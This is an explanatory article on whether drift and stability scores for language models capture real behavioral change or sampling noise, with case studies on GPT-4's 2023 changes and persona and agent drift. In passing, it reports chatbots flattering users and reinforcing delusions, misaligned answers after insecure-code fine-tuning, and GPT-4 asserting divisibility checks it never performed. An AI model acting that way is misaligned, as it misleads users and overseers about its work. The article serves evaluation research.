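# Do drift scores for language models measure behavior or sampling noise?

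## Drift scores, noise and the tests of what a score measures

A drift score measures how much a language model's outputs differ between two times, versions or conditions. A stability score measures how similar the outputs are when the model repeatedly receives the same prompt or an equivalent one. Researchers use these scores to check whether a provider has changed a model without notice, whether safety training has worn off after further training, and whether a model keeps its character over a long conversation. An early dispute, in 2023, was over how much GPT-4 had changed between March and June of that year.

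Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to one model, Qwen3-235B, with its randomness setting at zero, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (the words and fragments of words from which a model builds its text). At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Someone who had asked twice, a month apart, and happened to get one answer of each sort could have computed a distance between the two texts and reported it as drift, although that distance would not be evidence that the model had changed.

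A drift score needs to be validated. It should be zero when nothing has changed and stay the same when only irrelevant things change. It should also distinguish models already known to differ and agree with another measure of the same thing.

Papers use "drift" for different quantities. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, uses "baseline behavioural drift" for the variation among answers to the same prompt, which is a matter of stability. *The Wording Effect* (2026) uses "drift" for changes in benchmark results when the same problem is reworded. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses it for deviation from expert-validated reference answers, which is closer to a grade because computing it takes only a single snapshot of a model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language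 Models*, uses it for a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Two papers can therefore both report "high drift" while measuring different things.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets out the procedure. From the text so far, the model computes a number $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities:

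$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. The user sets the temperature, $\tau$. Lowering it concentrates more of the probability on the most likely token.

Krishnamurthy's toy example uses the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words, with logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The formula gives these probabilities (Krishnamurthy prints slightly different ones for temperatures 0.5 and 2). The last column is the chance that two independent draws from the unchanged model produce different words.

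| Temperature | cat | ball | car | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the token with the largest logit. Practitioners call this greedy decoding. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes it as a distribution collapsed onto one token.

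A model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already sampled, so an early difference leads to more differences later. If one answer contains "ball" where another contains "cat", the two will continue differently, and after a few hundred tokens they may share little wording. The distance between whole texts can therefore be large even when identical models produced them.

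In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat a model's behavior as the whole probability distribution over possible answers to a set of prompts, not as any single answer. A change in behavior is then a change in that distribution. They object to audits that use greedy decoding, because these check only the most likely token at each step. Suppose an update lowered the probability of "cat" from 0.66 to 0.45 and raised that of "ball" from 0.24 to 0.44. At temperature 0 the model would still write "cat" and the audit would find no change, but users at temperature 1 would get "ball" nearly twice as often.

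Comparing distributions also addresses the problem in the last column of the table. At temperature 1, a score that counted mismatches between old and new answers would be 0.50 even if the model had not changed. This value for an unchanged model is the score's noise floor. The distance that Gao and colleagues use adds the average similarity among the old answers to the average similarity among the new ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. This removes the variation within each set and leaves the difference between the sets. If similarity is 1 for the same word and 0 otherwise, the unchanged model at temperature 1 gives 0.503 + 0.503 − 2 × 0.503, which is zero. Comparing temperature 1 with temperature 0.5 gives 0.503 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.599, or about 0.064.

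### Decoding randomness and sampling error

That zero holds for the true probabilities, which are known only in the toy example. Evaluators have only a finite set of answers. This distinction is easy to miss because "sampling" can refer either to the model generating tokens or to the evaluator collecting answers.

Decoding randomness is the variation between answers that arises because the model draws each token from a probability distribution. This variation is part of the model's behavior. The difference between a model that helps with a dangerous request in 30% of its answers and one that never helps matters for safety, and even very careful measurement should still show it.

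Sampling error is the measurement error that comes from estimating a rate or distance from a finite number of answers or questions. With ten answers from the 30% model, the estimated rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 1.4 points. An evaluator who collects ten answers in March and ten in June will typically see a gap of about 20 points between the two rates even if the model hasn't changed. Collecting more answers shrinks this gap but doesn't change the model's underlying 30% rate.

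Questions bring sampling error of their own, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows by splitting the variance of a model's score $A$ over questions $x$ and random draws $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}_x[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]]$, which Wang calls data noise, arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different and equally good set of questions would have given a different average. The term $\mathrm{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$, prediction noise, comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Averaging many answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. If a model answers each of 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time and gets half right, its score still has a standard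 deviation of 5 questions from the choice of questions alone. An evaluator can ignore data noise when measuring performance on those exact questions, but not when drawing conclusions about the model's refusals or honesty in general.

Comparing both models question by question on the same test reduces noise considerably, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach conventional significance if the comparison ignores this pairing. Pairing alone lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

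Setting the temperature to 0 is a popular way to remove randomness, but it does not do so reliably, and it changes the behavior being measured. Lowering the temperature changes the average result as well as its spread, as Wang points out, so the evaluator measures a different behavior, which users at other settings may never see. Answers can also still vary at temperature 0, the setting at which He obtained the eighty answers. Nicholson counted distinct answers as a share of all runs and got 0.24 for the commercial model gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b on a local machine at temperature 0, compared with 0.99 for both models at 0.7. Even a perfectly repeatable model would score 0.05 or 0.03 on this measure, because it would give one distinct answer in 20 or 30 runs per prompt. *The Wording Effect* uses temperature 0 on the ground that it "removes sampling noise" and leaves only the effect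 of wording. Rewording may well move its scores by far more than rerunning would, but only rerunning the original wording can establish that.

### What else moves a score

A nuisance factor affects a score but isn't what the score is meant to measure. Which nuisance factors matter depends on how the score works, and most drift and stability scores belong to one of five families. Text-distance scores compare the wording of answers or numerical representations of their meaning. Label-flip scores count how often an answer changes category, such as from refusing to complying. Reasoning-step scores classify each step of a model's written reasoning by type and compare the resulting sequences. Questionnaire scores add up a model's replies to a personality or attitude inventory. Judge ratings come from a second language model, the judge, which grades each answer on a scale.

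Answer length affects nearly all drift scores. A longer answer has more words that can differ, more room for a caveat that a judge may read as a refusal, and more reasoning steps to compare. Style and format can distort scores in similar ways. Kaplan cites Dickson (2025), who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers in 0.68% of cases. The rate doubled when the prompt asked for answers in a structured data format. A change of format between two test dates could therefore be mistaken for a failure of safety training.

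The Feynman answers differed because of the serving hardware. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This shifts the logits slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the answer one user gets depends on how many other people are using it at that moment. When Horace He substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds and the standard one took 26, which partly explains why providers do not simply switch.

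*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same kind of effect from changing the number or model of GPUs, with the largest effect in models that reason at length before answering. *The Randomness Floor* (2026), which measures how far next-token distributions are from random, found a small but statistically clear trend with the order of its runs. The paper attributes this to hardware state or numerical precision and advises shuffling the order of prompts and temperatures. An evaluator who ran all of version A before version B would have recorded that trend as a difference between the versions.

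Judges also err. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of judges that favor familiar text, anchor on earlier grades and bunch their ratings. Kaplan argues that much of this is harmless for detecting drift, because a bias that stays the same before and after a change cancels in the comparison, unless the change falls wholly within the judge's blind spots. This holds only if the bias affects both versions' scores equally. A judge with a constant preference for long answers will inflate the newer version's scores more if that version writes longer answers.

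### Reliability, validity and the length problem

Psychologists faced most of these difficulties decades ago when testing intelligence and character. They distinguish reliability, which is how closely a measurement repeats when nothing has changed, from validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put the two on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. Repeating the same test the next day tests reliability, while comparing a questionnaire with the person's later behavior is closer to a test of validity.

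Kaplan uses the analogy of a laboratory scale to argue for reliability. Before trusting a scale, one checks that it gives the same reading for the same object twice, that it reads 100 grams for a 100-gram weight, and how small a difference it can detect. Kaplan's null test, which compares two independent samples from one unchanged model, is the equivalent of weighing the same object twice. Kaplan runs this test on two open models.

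A score can pass that check and still measure the wrong thing. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examines a widely used text score. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and the score is high when the arrows of many texts point the same way. Computing the score twice on the same texts gives the same number. The test used 20,000 comments of at least 150 words, each cut to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the writers and topics were the same at every length. Similarity rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, and a second embedding model, BGE, gave a larger rise, from 0.452 to 0.612.

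Average similarity rises with text length because the vectors for longer texts lie closer to a direction that all texts share. Subtracting this common direction does not fix the score, because similarity then falls and rises again as texts get longer. Anyone who used the score to compare a model before and after an update that lengthened its answers would conclude that the model had become more uniform, and would get the same result every time.

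### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's remedy starts from the observation that every test is a "trait-method unit". Part of the score comes from the trait and part from the way of measuring it. One trait measured in one way cannot reveal how much is which, so they ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and a table of all the correlations. (A correlation is 1 when two scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they are unrelated.) They then look for four things:

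1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, with correlations clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is convergent validity.
2. That agreement should exceed the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern, whichever methods measure them.

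All the requirements except agreement concern discriminant validity, a measure's independence from what it is not meant to capture. Most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske assembled failed to meet the requirements, even though they sound modest. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty, but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings were reliable (.82 for courtesy), but they mainly captured whether classmates thought well of the child.

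For language models, the "individuals" can be pairs of model versions. In the following example, whose numbers are invented, an evaluator uses two methods to measure two traits across 100 such pairs. The traits are the change in willingness to refuse and the change in answer length. The first method, text distance, measures how far the opening sentences of answers have moved toward or away from stock refusals, and how many words an editor would have to add or delete to turn the old answers into the new ones. The second method is a judge that labels each answer as refusing or complying and as short or long. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

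Invented matrix in which the refusal scores pass:

| | Refusal, text | Length, text | Refusal, judge | Length, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, text | (.88) | | | |
| Length, text | .25 | (.91) | | |
| Refusal, judge | .68 | .15 | (.85) | |
| Length, judge | .12 | .74 | .22 | (.90) |

The two refusal scores correlate .68 although they come from different methods. Refusal scored by one method correlates only .12 and .15 with length scored by the other, and refusal and length scored by the same method correlate only .25 and .22. The relation between the two traits is weak and positive both within and across methods, so the pattern is consistent too, but two traits give only one relation to check, and a serious study would want at least three. An evaluator with this table has grounds to say that the text score measures change in refusal and not merely in length.

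Invented matrix in which the method explains the agreement:

| | Refusal, text | Length, text | Refusal, judge | Length, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, text | (.88) | | | |
| Length, text | .82 | (.91) | | |
| Refusal, judge | .38 | .37 | (.85) | |
| Length, judge | .40 | .39 | .71 | (.90) |

The reliabilities are the same as before. The two refusal scores correlate .38, which is far beyond chance with 100 pairs, but the other correlations show why that figure alone can't validate the score. The text-distance refusal score correlates slightly more with the judge's length labels (.40) than with the judge's refusal labels. Within text distance, refusal and length correlate .82, which is almost as high as the refusal score's reliability. These correlations would arise if any rewording increased text distance, if the judge's overall impression of an answer affected both of its labels,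 and if versions with bigger updates changed somewhat in every respect. The .38 would then reflect how much the versions changed overall and nothing specific to refusal.

Published checks on drift scores often stop at a single correlation. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) scores changes in a model's reasoning. It reports "convergent validity" because two of its metrics rank 14 conditions almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.985 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two metrics inside one instrument are similar methods, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's scale. *ContextEcho* (2026) compares a judge's ratings of persona drift with a fingerprint computed without a judge. But three of the fingerprint's six features are answer length, line breaks and em dash count. If the judge's ratings also depend on length and layout, the two measures will agree for that reason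 alone.

Some methods fail to converge. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, automatic text-similarity scores accounted for less than 2% of the variance in human judgments of how faithful answers were to the expert references. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, such disagreement may mean that either method is bad, that both are, or that the trait is not a single thing, so it does not by itself show that the automatic scores are at fault.

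The matrix has limits. Its discriminant evidence covers only the rival traits that the evaluator included, so ruling out length does not rule out politeness. Correlations also require variation. If almost none of the 100 updates had affected refusal, even two excellent refusal scores would hardly correlate. The line between trait and method also depends on the question. A slightly altered copy of a model on a provider's server is a source of error for someone studying the model's values, but it is what Gao and colleagues wanted to detect.

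Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, also object that raw correlations mix true relations with measurement error and that the original guidelines came without formal tests. Their update keeps the logic of the guidelines but estimates the correlations after correcting for error and tests each guideline. Sakhawat and colleagues apply the idea to language models by writing an observed shift as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error. However, their table assigns existing metrics to traits and methods, while Campbell and Fiske's table contains correlations, which have to be computed from data.

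### Known groups and controls

A known-groups design takes less work than a full matrix. Researchers take models already known to differ on the trait and check whether the score tells them apart. Gao and colleagues tested their distance this way, on models that they had compressed to lower numerical precision, watermarked, fine-tuned or swapped for another model. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected compression and watermarking in a median of 77.4% of trials. It did much worse against the mildest compression, so a finding of "no change" from this test is weak evidence against changes that small.

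A score that separates known groups responds to some difference between them, which may not be the difference it is meant to measure. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. That is a success for a test of whether two models are identical, but it would be a warning about a score meant to track safety, since harmless training would change the score too. Because refusals tend to be short, groups that differ in refusal usually differ in length as well, so the comparison is most informative when the evaluator has matched the answers for length or shown that length alone does not separate the groups.

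Controls apply the same reasoning to changes that the evaluator makes on purpose. A positive control is a change that should move the score, and a negative control is one that should not. *DRIFTLENS* includes both. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling the model about a major event in the user's life raised one of the paper's metrics by 77.8% over the noise floor, while meaningless additions to the prompt raised it by 11.3%, which was not statistically significant. The contrast is persuasive, although a study with more data might have found the smaller increase significant too.

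A negative control is most informative when it varies only the suspected nuisance factor. Putting meaningless words in a prompt tests whether those words affect a score, but not whether length does. To test for length, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* built fifty placebo series in which only length varied, and plotted their average against the similarity scores of the real texts. The same could be done for a model update by trimming the new answers to the length of the old ones and recomputing the drift score.

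## GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By July 2023, many enthusiasts had believed for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). OpenAI denied having degraded the model. That month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported measurements that seemed to prove the enthusiasts right. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI still offered through its programming interface (API). The researchers set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low.

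The first version of the paper covered four tasks: recognizing prime numbers, responding to sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. A revision that October added a second mathematical task, opinion polls, medical exam questions and a question-answering agent that searches Wikipedia. For every task the researchers recorded a main score, such as accuracy, the length of the answers, and the share of prompts on which the March and June models gave different final answers.

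### The prime-number test

A typical question was whether 17077 is prime, with an instruction to think step by step before answering yes or no. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 such questions fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. News outlets ran headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that labels every number prime would therefore score 100% on this test, even with no arithmetic ability. If an update made it label every number composite, its score would drop to 0%, though its arithmetic ability wouldn't have changed. With 500 composite numbers added to the test, the model would score 50% both before and after the update.

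Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on composites, which the original test had left out. They used 500 numbers in the same range as the original ones, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". For GPT-3.5 it was the other way round. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their usual guess had changed.

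The revised paper adds 500 composites and cites their critique. GPT-4's accuracy on the full 1,000 questions fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, much less than the earlier 95-point fall. But if the March version of GPT-4 had always guessed "prime", it would have scored about 50%, not 84%. The table splits each total into scores for primes and composites. GPT-4's composite scores are calculated by subtraction, assuming its answers to the primes were the same in both versions of the paper.

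| | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| "Prime" unless the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | 67% | 84% |

The last row helps reconcile the two sets of results. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who checked only the last digit would therefore score 84%, the same as the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to block this shortcut. The published transcripts are consistent with GPT-4 using it, though the matching scores don't prove that it did. The March version correctly identified 16450 and 9175 as composite, but called 4323 prime after getting the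 division by 3 wrong.

The June version also stopped showing any work. Its answers averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]", compared with 638.3 in March. Without the instruction to think step by step, even the March version got only 59.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the written steps were gone, but thought this mattered little because the March version often listed the possible divisors and then asserted that none of them worked, without dividing. They admit that the line between carrying out the procedure and pretending to is unclear.

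The results on the second mathematical task are harder to explain as a change of habit. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1 (13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1). The models had to count the happy numbers in short intervals, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The June version usually answered that there was one, so a fixed guess is right about a third of the time and can't account for the March score. But when the prompt did not ask for steps, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The March version did better only when it wrote out its working, which the June version no longer did when asked.

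### Code that failed because of its wrapping

For the code task, Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy programming problems directly to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting three backquotes before and after its code, a convention that makes chat windows display it neatly, and LeetCode couldn't run submissions that contained them. A model that solved all 50 problems would drop from 100% to 0% if it started adding the backquotes, even if its code stayed the same.

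Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper never checked whether the code was correct. In the revision, which does check, 26 of the 50 March solutions (52%) and 35 of the 50 June solutions (70%) passed once the extra text was removed. So the June version had written at least 30 correct programs that the original score counted as failures. Fifty problems are enough to rule out the collapse that the original score suggested, but too few to establish that GPT-4 had become a better programmer. The 18-point gain is only about two standard errors if one ignores that both versions were given the same problems.

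Formatting could also produce a false improvement. The question-answering agent expected replies in a fixed layout, and GPT-4's score with it rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example that Chen and colleagues print, the March version correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but the agent returned an error because the reply was in the wrong layout.

### Outputs, behavior and capability

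The dispute mixed three different claims. The first is that the outputs changed, so the June version gave different answers to the same prompts. The second is that the behavior changed, meaning that the probabilities of different kinds of answer shifted and the difference would appear again in new samples. The third and strongest is that the capability fell, meaning that the model could no longer do something it used to do, however it was prompted.

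Narayanan and Kapoor base their distinction between capability and behavior on how companies train these models. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that a company does not repeat it for the same model. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can bring out or suppress a capability. They therefore expected behavior to vary from month to month while capabilities stayed largely the same. This expectation is a reason to doubt that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, but it is not a measurement of them.

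GPT-4's outputs and behavior almost certainly changed between March and June. Besides the change in arithmetic, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1% in June, and it directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. The evidence for a fall in capability is weak. On code, the corrected scores rose. On arithmetic, a fair test would have needed a prompt that got the June version to write out its working, but Chen and colleagues compared only the standard instruction with no instruction. With such a prompt, the June version might or might not have done as well as the March version.

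The researchers made weaker claims than the headlines. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the main message was that such drifts happen and need continuous monitoring. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, he called it "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving. The revision attributes much of the drift to GPT-4 following instructions less closely, and adds a test in which the model must answer yes or no inside square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalized the word. A person would hardly notice the change, but it might break a program that reads the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, since prompts that took effort to develop stop working.

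### How often a version disagreed with itself

Chen and colleagues measured sampling noise for one model on one task. When they ran the March version of GPT-3.5 twice on 1,506 opinion-poll questions, 2.8% of its answers differed between runs. For the June version, 7.0% differed. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed, so decoding randomness does not account for most of that change.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" doesn't report how often GPT-4 changed its answers when questions were repeated. It notes only that repeating a prime-number question led to the same conclusion by slightly different steps. If GPT-4 had changed 7% of its answers on repetition, its score on the 500 primes could have moved by roughly 7 points at most, even if every change went the same way, but it moved by 95. With 1,000 questions per version, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a drop of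 about 17 standard errors, so sampling error doesn't explain the change either.

The smaller changes could easily be noise, such as the gain of about two points that both models made on 467 visual puzzles. The large falls were real changes, but the test set and the formatting rule made them look like a loss of skill. A second run would have shown the same falls and would not have corrected that impression.

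### Repeat measurements in 2025 and 2026

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, report a reversal as striking as the one on primes. They used SpiralBench, a test in which one language model plays a trusting user with odd ideas and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. A judge, GPT-5, then scores the chatbot's good behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and its bad behavior, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions. In August 2025 the ChatGPT-5 model that OpenAI served through its API scored about ten times higher on bad behavior than on good. In early October, under the same name, good behavior was well ahead. (Human graders of the October conversations put the ratio at about 2.6 to 1.)

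Kirgis and colleagues did not measure how much their scores vary between repeated runs. They took the August scores from SpiralBench's original run, keeping only the 14 opening prompts they had used themselves, and they report no second run on either date. Repeated runs matter more for long conversations than for questions about prime numbers, because small early differences can grow over 20 turns. The study's research assistants noted that some chatbots switched abruptly from encouraging a delusion to urging the user to get help.

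Two other facts make noise an unlikely explanation. First, GPT-4o scored about the same on both occasions when tested through the API, so a general shift in the judge or the simulated user is unlikely. Second, OpenAI had announced a change to the model. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update meant to improve how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress. On OpenAI's test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6% for the updated one. OpenAI had built that test around cases its existing models handled badly, which exaggerates any improvement but is very unlikely to account for the whole 65-point rise. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge changed little, from 46% to 44%.

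Kirgis and colleagues write that the version stayed the same between their two measurements, but only the name was sure to be the same, because it referred to whatever snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. They also found nearly twice as much bad behavior from GPT-4o through the API as in the ChatGPT app, so anyone who tested one in August and the other in October could have mistaken that gap for drift.

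Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, included a repeat measurement. He or she asked a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university, with 5,400 requests in September 2025, again in September 2026 and again five weeks later. The model's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations over the year and was 0.38 in the repeat. A joint test of nine such effects found a change over the year (p = 0.005), though no single effect changed significantly under the strictest analysis. Three of the nine changed about as much in the five weeks as in the year.

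Facchini reports that the yearly change in the elite preference was ten times the five-week change. That ratio overstates the result because its denominator is a difference of only 0.01. The study's error margins imply that two runs of an unchanged model would typically differ by about 0.03, which would make the ratio three or four. A repeat after five weeks is also an imperfect null test, since the provider could have altered something in the meantime. The risk of mistaking instability for drift is clearest in another model from the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose elite preference halved in five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17. Facchini treats the halving as instability because the preference had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run.

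## Distance between texts as a measure of drift

Chen and colleagues could count correct answers, and Facchini could compare sums of money. But most language model output is free text with no answer key, so many drift and stability scores measure how far apart two texts are.

### Word overlap

The simplest of these scores compare words. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives two possible answers to a medical question: "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". These give the same advice but share only three of seven words, so their similarity is 0.43. Adding "not" before "suggested" in the first answer would reverse the advice,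 but the new version would share five of six words with the original, for a similarity of 0.83.

Besides counting distinct answers, Nicholson used Jaccard similarity to measure how much the answers of gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b vary when nothing has changed. The prompts ranged from loose requests, such as advice on starting a vegetable garden, to tightly constrained ones, such as a translation in exactly two sentences. Nicholson ran each prompt repeatedly at temperatures 0 and 0.7, then did the same with synonyms and small rewordings. The table shows the average distance between answers (one minus the similarity).

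| Model | Temperature | Same prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

At temperature 0.7, the distance between gpt-4o-mini's answers is 0.56 when the prompt is reworded and 0.48 when it stays the same. The 0.56 alone could make the model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. At temperature 0, rewording accounts for most of the distance.

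Nicholson's "baseline behavioural drift" is therefore a noise floor. The share of distinct answers can't serve even as a noise floor at temperature 0.7, because it was already near its maximum for identical prompts and rewording could hardly raise it.

Nicholson also calls word-based measures a conservative lower bound on behavioral drift, while warning that they count harmless paraphrases as drift. They can't be a lower bound if they also overestimate drift. The radiation example shows both overestimates and underestimates.

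### Embedding distance

Embeddings are meant to solve the paraphrase problem. If the encoder (the model that computes the embeddings) gives two texts the vectors $u$ and $v$, the usual drift score is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the distance is 0.04.

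*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) uses this score to check whether a model keeps to an assigned persona. One model plays a client with a job, a home city and a worry, and talks to another model. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the client what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They repeat the questions at set points during the conversation, at temperature 0, and record the distance between each new answer and the original.

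Luo and Laban justify the score by assuming that embeddings barely change under paraphrase. Even if that were exactly true, the distance could grow for reasons other than a lost persona. A client who stays in character might still describe coping with stress differently after receiving good advice. The answers might also get shorter as the client picks up the clipped style of the chat.

Their main experiment avoids some of these problems because it compares two conditions. In one, the client receives an ordinary transcript. In the other, the software labels every earlier remark as the client's own or its partner's. Relabeling lowered the drift score by between 0.006 and 0.042, depending on the model and the question. A noise floor that is the same in both conditions cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Human annotators also checked for "echoing", in which one speaker takes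 over the other's role. When the same model played both parts, they found echoing in 19% to 82% of ordinary conversations and in none of the relabeled ones. The embedding score therefore fell along with a much more obvious failure.

The size of the score is harder to interpret. In Luo and Laban's larger dataset, generated at temperature 0.7, the average distance between whole conversations within a single persona ranged from 0.08 to 0.34, depending on which models were talking. This range shows that a distance of 0.04 could be large or trivial, depending on the texts. It can't be used as the noise floor for the probe questions, because it comes from whole conversations.

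*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) uses the same quantity to measure a model's confidence instead. It averages the cosine similarity between an answer and further answers to the same prompt, then rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. A low score would count as doubt about the answer, while Nicholson would count similar variation as drift. Such variation can occur without any change in the model.

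### The Agent Stability Index

Some researchers combine text distances with other measures. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the Agent Stability Index for systems in which several language models divide a task and call software tools. The index averages twelve components in four weighted groups.

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Embedding similarity of answers; similarity of written reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
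| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; their order; their settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages per handoff; adherence to roles |
| Behavioral boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions set the baseline, and it counts as drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

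Answer length is a nuisance factor for most drift scores, but this index includes it by definition, with a weight of 0.067 (a third of 0.20), the same as human intervention. If everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall to 0.93 whether answer length became completely erratic or people had to override the system constantly. The index can't distinguish between these two problems, and neither would trigger the alarm. Answer length can also affect the index a second time through embedding similarity, which has a weight of 0.10.

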